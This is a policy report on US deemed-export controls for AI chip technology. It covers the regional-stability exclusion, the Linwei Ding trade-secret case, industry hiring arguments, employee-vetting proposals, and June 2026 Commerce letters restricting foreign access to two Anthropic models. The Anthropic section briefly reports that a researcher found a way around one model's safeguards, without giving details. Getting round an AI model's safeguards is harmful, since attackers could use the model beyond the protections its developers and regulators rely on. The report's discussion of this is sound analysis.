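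Recent chip cases have involved companies' exports to customers. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems settled with BIS for $95 million over design tools and technology that went to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. Some of it was 3E991 technology, which a Chinese employee in California could normally see without a licence. Sending it to the university required a licence because the university was on the list.

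In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 53 administrative enforcement actions, and its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions. BIS describes none of the cases in its published lists as a deemed export. Miller & Chevalier's review of the main cases up to June 2026 does not include one either. Bosch, which paid about $36 million that month, had supplied Huawei with sensors and software made in Germany.

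BIS does check compliance with the rule, despite the shortage of cases. Export Compliance Daily (2021) reported that the bureau had made more than 658 enforcement visits to companies in 2020 as part of its deemed-export checks. But a release in an office leaves no customs record, and investigators often learn of one only if the company or an employee tells them. BIS also closes many matters of all kinds without a penalty, and in fiscal 2025 it sent 455 warning letters. Some of these may have concerned deemed exports, but BIS does not normally publish the letters.

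## Whether the exclusion should stay

BIS has published few deemed-export cases, and none shows whether letting Chinese engineers work on AI chip designs has done harm. The argument for ending the exclusion is that engineers keep what they learn.

### What an engineer takes home

BIS can refuse a licence to email a design to Shanghai, but it cannot take back what a Chinese engineer in California learns from two years of work on a data-centre processor. BIS accepted this point when it let people keep using technology they had received before October 2022. The engineer may lawfully go home with her knowledge. She would need a licence to explain the design to a new employer in Shenzhen, but to enforce that requirement BIS would have to find out about a conversation in a Chinese office and then punish someone living in China. The government's best chance to stop the transfer is before she opens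 the file, but the exclusion lets her open it without a licence.

The size of the loss depends on what she can remember. Nobody memorises the RTL code of a modern processor. She is more likely to remember how the team arranged the on-chip network, how much memory it put beside the multipliers and which ideas it tried and dropped. Those details could save a competitor months, but only if it already has engineers who can use them, and such a company might well reach similar answers by itself.

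Manufacturing knowledge is probably a greater risk than chip designs. Chinese companies such as Huawei already design AI processors but have more trouble getting enough of them made. This justifies the stricter treatment of gate-all-around recipes better than any of the official explanations do, though BIS has not given it as its reason.

Critics of the exclusion could also use the reasoning behind the November 2026 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security called its new limits on overseas data centres "a logical extension of existing controls", since a Chinese company that may not buy the chips should not be able to rent large numbers of them. By the same logic, a company that may not send a design to China should not teach it to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen. But a Chinese company that rents chips gets the computing power immediately, while it would gain from the engineer's knowledge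 only if she left the United States and worked for it.

### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, took AI chip secrets from the company while building a business in China. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files covered Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Meanwhile he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. Prosecutors said he told Google about neither, and that he had an intern use his badge so that he would appear to be in the office when he was in China.

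In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August the judge threw out part of the conviction, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported, removing the espionage counts. In his order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

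The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that month that he was appealing his conviction.

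Ending the exclusion would not have stopped Ding. He got his green card in 2021, so he was no longer a foreign person when the uploads began, and Google could show him any design without a licence. The uploads also began five months before BIS created the AI chip controls. A licence requirement would instead have affected Google's Chinese engineers on temporary visas.

The case also weakens the argument that the exclusion is justified because other laws already punish theft. They did punish Ding, but only after he had copied files for almost a year and downloaded them to his own computer. The sentencing guidelines suggested zero to six months, but the judge thought that too lenient and imposed a longer sentence, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Trade-secret cases also depend on which documents contain trade secrets. Infobae,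 citing Reuters, reported that about 14,000 pages were involved, of which 105 contained trade secrets. The defence argued that many of the documents were available to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors.

An engineer who takes home only what she remembers would be much harder to prosecute. Trade-secret law leaves people free to use the general skills they gain in a job, and without a copied file it is hard to tell a skill from a secret. Export law is clearer about files, because anyone who carries an unpublished 3A090 design to China without a licence breaks the EAR, with or without the exclusion.

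### The engineers the industry relies on

The case for the exclusion is mostly about hiring. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) cited a forecast that the US chip industry would be short of 67,000 technicians, computer scientists and engineers by 2030. The forecast put the gap for engineers with master's degrees or doctorates at about 17,000, and estimated that 16,000 foreign engineers at that level leave the United States each year. It comes from the industry's own lobby group and dates from July 2023, when the exclusion was already in force, so losing access to AI chip designs cannot have driven those engineers away.

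More recent figures cover AI researchers, who are only a rough guide to chip designers. Just Security's July 2026 article *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reported that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. It also reported that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. If chip designers behave similarly, most Chinese engineers who learn an American company's designs stay in the United States, and a licence requirement would delay all of them to stop the minority who leave.

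Some engineers who were refused a licence would go to competitors. An engineer who has just finished a doctorate at an American university already knows a great deal about chip design, and if she cannot work on AI processors in California, she can look for a job in Shenzhen. Just Security describes Chinese state programmes that recruit people like her. But she would be less useful to a Chinese company than someone who had spent five years on Nvidia's designs, so refusing her a licence would still serve some purpose.

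The Semiconductor Industry Association argued that even a policy of approving most applications would discourage companies from hiring these engineers, because each would have to wait for a licence before starting work. The wait would be about two months at the average processing time in 2025. More seriously, the association said that in several cases BIS granted deemed-export licences with conditions so strict that the employee could not do the job. It did not name the companies or describe the conditions, so the claim is hard to check.

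The association also said that deemed exports were "unique to the EAR" and put American companies at a disadvantage. "Unique" is an overstatement, because US arms-export rules have an equivalent, and since May 2022 Japan has required permission for some transfers of technology to residents under strong foreign influence. But few governments go as far as the United States, and a Chinese engineer who needs a licence in Texas can often do the same work in Europe without one.

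American companies have needed licences for Chinese chip designers before, under the 3E002 control on processor cores, and the industry led the world while that control applied. But BIS generally approves those licences for civilian users. For AI chip technology, it set a presumption of denial for China in October 2023 and a presumption of approval for most of the other countries on the list. If BIS had deleted the exclusion then and changed nothing else, it would probably have approved a licence for a Vietnamese engineer after a wait and refused one for a Chinese engineer.

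### What BIS asked in 2023

When BIS extended the chip controls to many more countries in October 2023, it also asked for public comment on the exclusion. It asked how requiring licences for deemed exports and deemed reexports would affect companies, how companies protect their technology, and what part foreign employees play in keeping the United States ahead. BIS later extended the comment deadline from 18 December to 17 January 2024, according to the Federal Register.

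In the same rule, BIS closed a gap in the exclusion. The national-security controls on 4D001 software and 4E001 technology also covered material for AI computers, so sharing it with a Chinese engineer could require a licence even though the regional-stability control did not apply to her. BIS said it had left this material in by mistake in 2022, and removed it so that the controls would not undermine the exclusion. BIS would have had little reason to do this if it were preparing to abolish the exclusion.

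The Semiconductor Industry Association answered on the last day. It asked BIS to keep the exclusion and extend it to 3E002 and the 4E001 technology for other high-performance computers. It argued that 3E002 overlaps considerably with the AI chip entry, so the exclusion is of limited use to a company that can show a Chinese engineer the rest of a processor but not its cores. The association spent most of its answer on hiring and did not describe how its members protect designs from theft by their own staff, although BIS had asked.

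By June 2026 BIS had neither ended the exclusion nor extended it to 3E002. For newer technology it tried other approaches, such as the general licence for gate-all-around transistors, which requires annual reports on Chinese staff.

Annual reports could be a compromise for AI chips too. Companies could keep hiring Chinese engineers without waiting for licences, and the government would learn who works on the most powerful designs, which it does not know now. But the reports would not stop engineers from going home with what they know, and they would give companies a reason to prefer staff they don't have to report.

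Both sides can argue their case again in comments on the November 2026 rule, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. However, BIS invited comments on the rule's revisions and additions, and the exclusion is not among the changes it described.

### The June 2026 letters

BIS can restrict a company's foreign staff without amending the regulations, as it showed in June 2026 in a dispute over AI models that did not involve chip designs.

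On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter requiring Anthropic, an American AI company, to get a licence before releasing two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traced the letter to a warning from an Amazon researcher who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that attackers might use. Anthropic replied that the same weakness affected models that had been on sale for months. Because it could not sort its customers by nationality, it suspended both models worldwide and kept its foreign staff away from them.

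Deemed-export rules usually depend on which country a person comes from, but in this case a British employee in San Francisco lost access just as a Chinese one did.

A second letter, on 26 June, lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's own foreign employees and for a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that this covered "deemed exports and reexports". The letter did not deal with Fable 5, so the requirement for that model continued until 30 June, when the department lifted the remaining controls.

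The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis published on Mondaq, identified two legal grounds in the first letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR, under which BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for particular transfers because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user in countries such as China and Russia.

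Mayer Brown doubted that these grounds could support so broad a requirement. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered all foreign persons worldwide. The EAR define technology by the item it is needed to develop, produce or use, but the letter treated a model as controlled technology without naming such an item. The only earlier control in this area, on model weights, covered the trained parameters and not the model as a service, and BIS never enforced it.

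Another objection was that using a model over the internet is not an export. BIS had taken that position on cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, BIS concluded in the 2011 opinion that a cloud provider needs no deemed-export licence for foreign IT staff who can reach controlled data on its network. That opinion concerned customers' data, though, so it does not settle whether a company needs a licence when its foreign staff use its own product. Mayer Brown also pointed to a bill then before Congress that would let BIS regulate remote access, which BIS would hardly need if it already had the power.

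Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the requirement struck down. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, which removed most of what the company was asking the court to undo.

A similar letter about chip designs would avoid some of these objections. 3E001 technology is on the control list, and nobody disputes that showing a design to a foreign colleague is a release. BIS would still need a legal basis for the letter, such as a finding of unacceptable risk under § 744.22(b), but the regional-stability exclusion would not exempt the company. BIS could therefore require one chip company to get licences for its Chinese designers without requiring the same of its competitors.

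Supporters can cite this power as a reason to keep the exclusion, because the government can act against a particular danger it learns of without making every company apply for licences. The drawback is unpredictability. BIS normally sends such letters without publishing them or asking for comments, and a company can suddenly lose part of its workforce on a project. Just Security, citing The Information, wrote that administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American AI companies from the most advanced models, but had left the idea out of a June executive order after the industry objected.

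### Vetting people instead of nationalities

Several groups have proposed judging each employee by conduct and connections, giving less weight to nationality. A 2024 report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended that policies to protect research should not target people by national origin or ethnicity. It raised concerns about the lasting effects of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that prosecuted researchers with Chinese ties. In March 2026 the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, called excluding people by nationality "strategic self-harm". It proposed keeping education and basic research open and putting tighter safeguards on clearly defined sensitive fields. AI chip design could be one of those fields, so supporters of this approach could still favour some limits on it.

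Just Security's more detailed proposal was written for AI companies, but a chip company could use the same scheme. It scales the vetting to the harm an employee could do. Most staff would only have their immigration status checked and their names screened against restricted-party lists. Those who work with unreleased models or test for weapons-related risks would also answer questions about travel, money and continuing contacts abroad. The few who could copy a model's weights would go through something close to a security clearance, with repeated checks. In a chip company, that last group might be the people who can copy a processor's whole design.

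BIS could offer American employers the screening route that § 734.20(c) gives foreign companies. For 3E002 cores, that would meet much of the Semiconductor Industry Association's request. BIS could also make screening a condition of the exclusion for AI chips. Deciding which ties to China count would be difficult, because a test that includes ordinary family contact comes close to a test of nationality.

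Screening would also have to continue after hiring. Google hired Ding in 2019, before he had the contacts that prosecutors later described. Screening would have to include permanent residents too, whom deemed-export rules do not cover, and a company that checked them but not citizens in the same jobs could break anti-discrimination law.

State law is another obstacle, particularly in California, where many AI and chip companies are based. If an employer there hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background, it must tell the person what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the person ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because companies should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate.

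Just Security suggested that the government could do the sensitive part of the vetting. In early June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on securing their best models, and listed help with vetting staff as one option. The agencies would keep the intelligence and send the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state rules for a narrow set of sensitive jobs. Either change would make vetting easier for employers, but an engineer who lost access to her project might never learn why or be able to correct a mistake.
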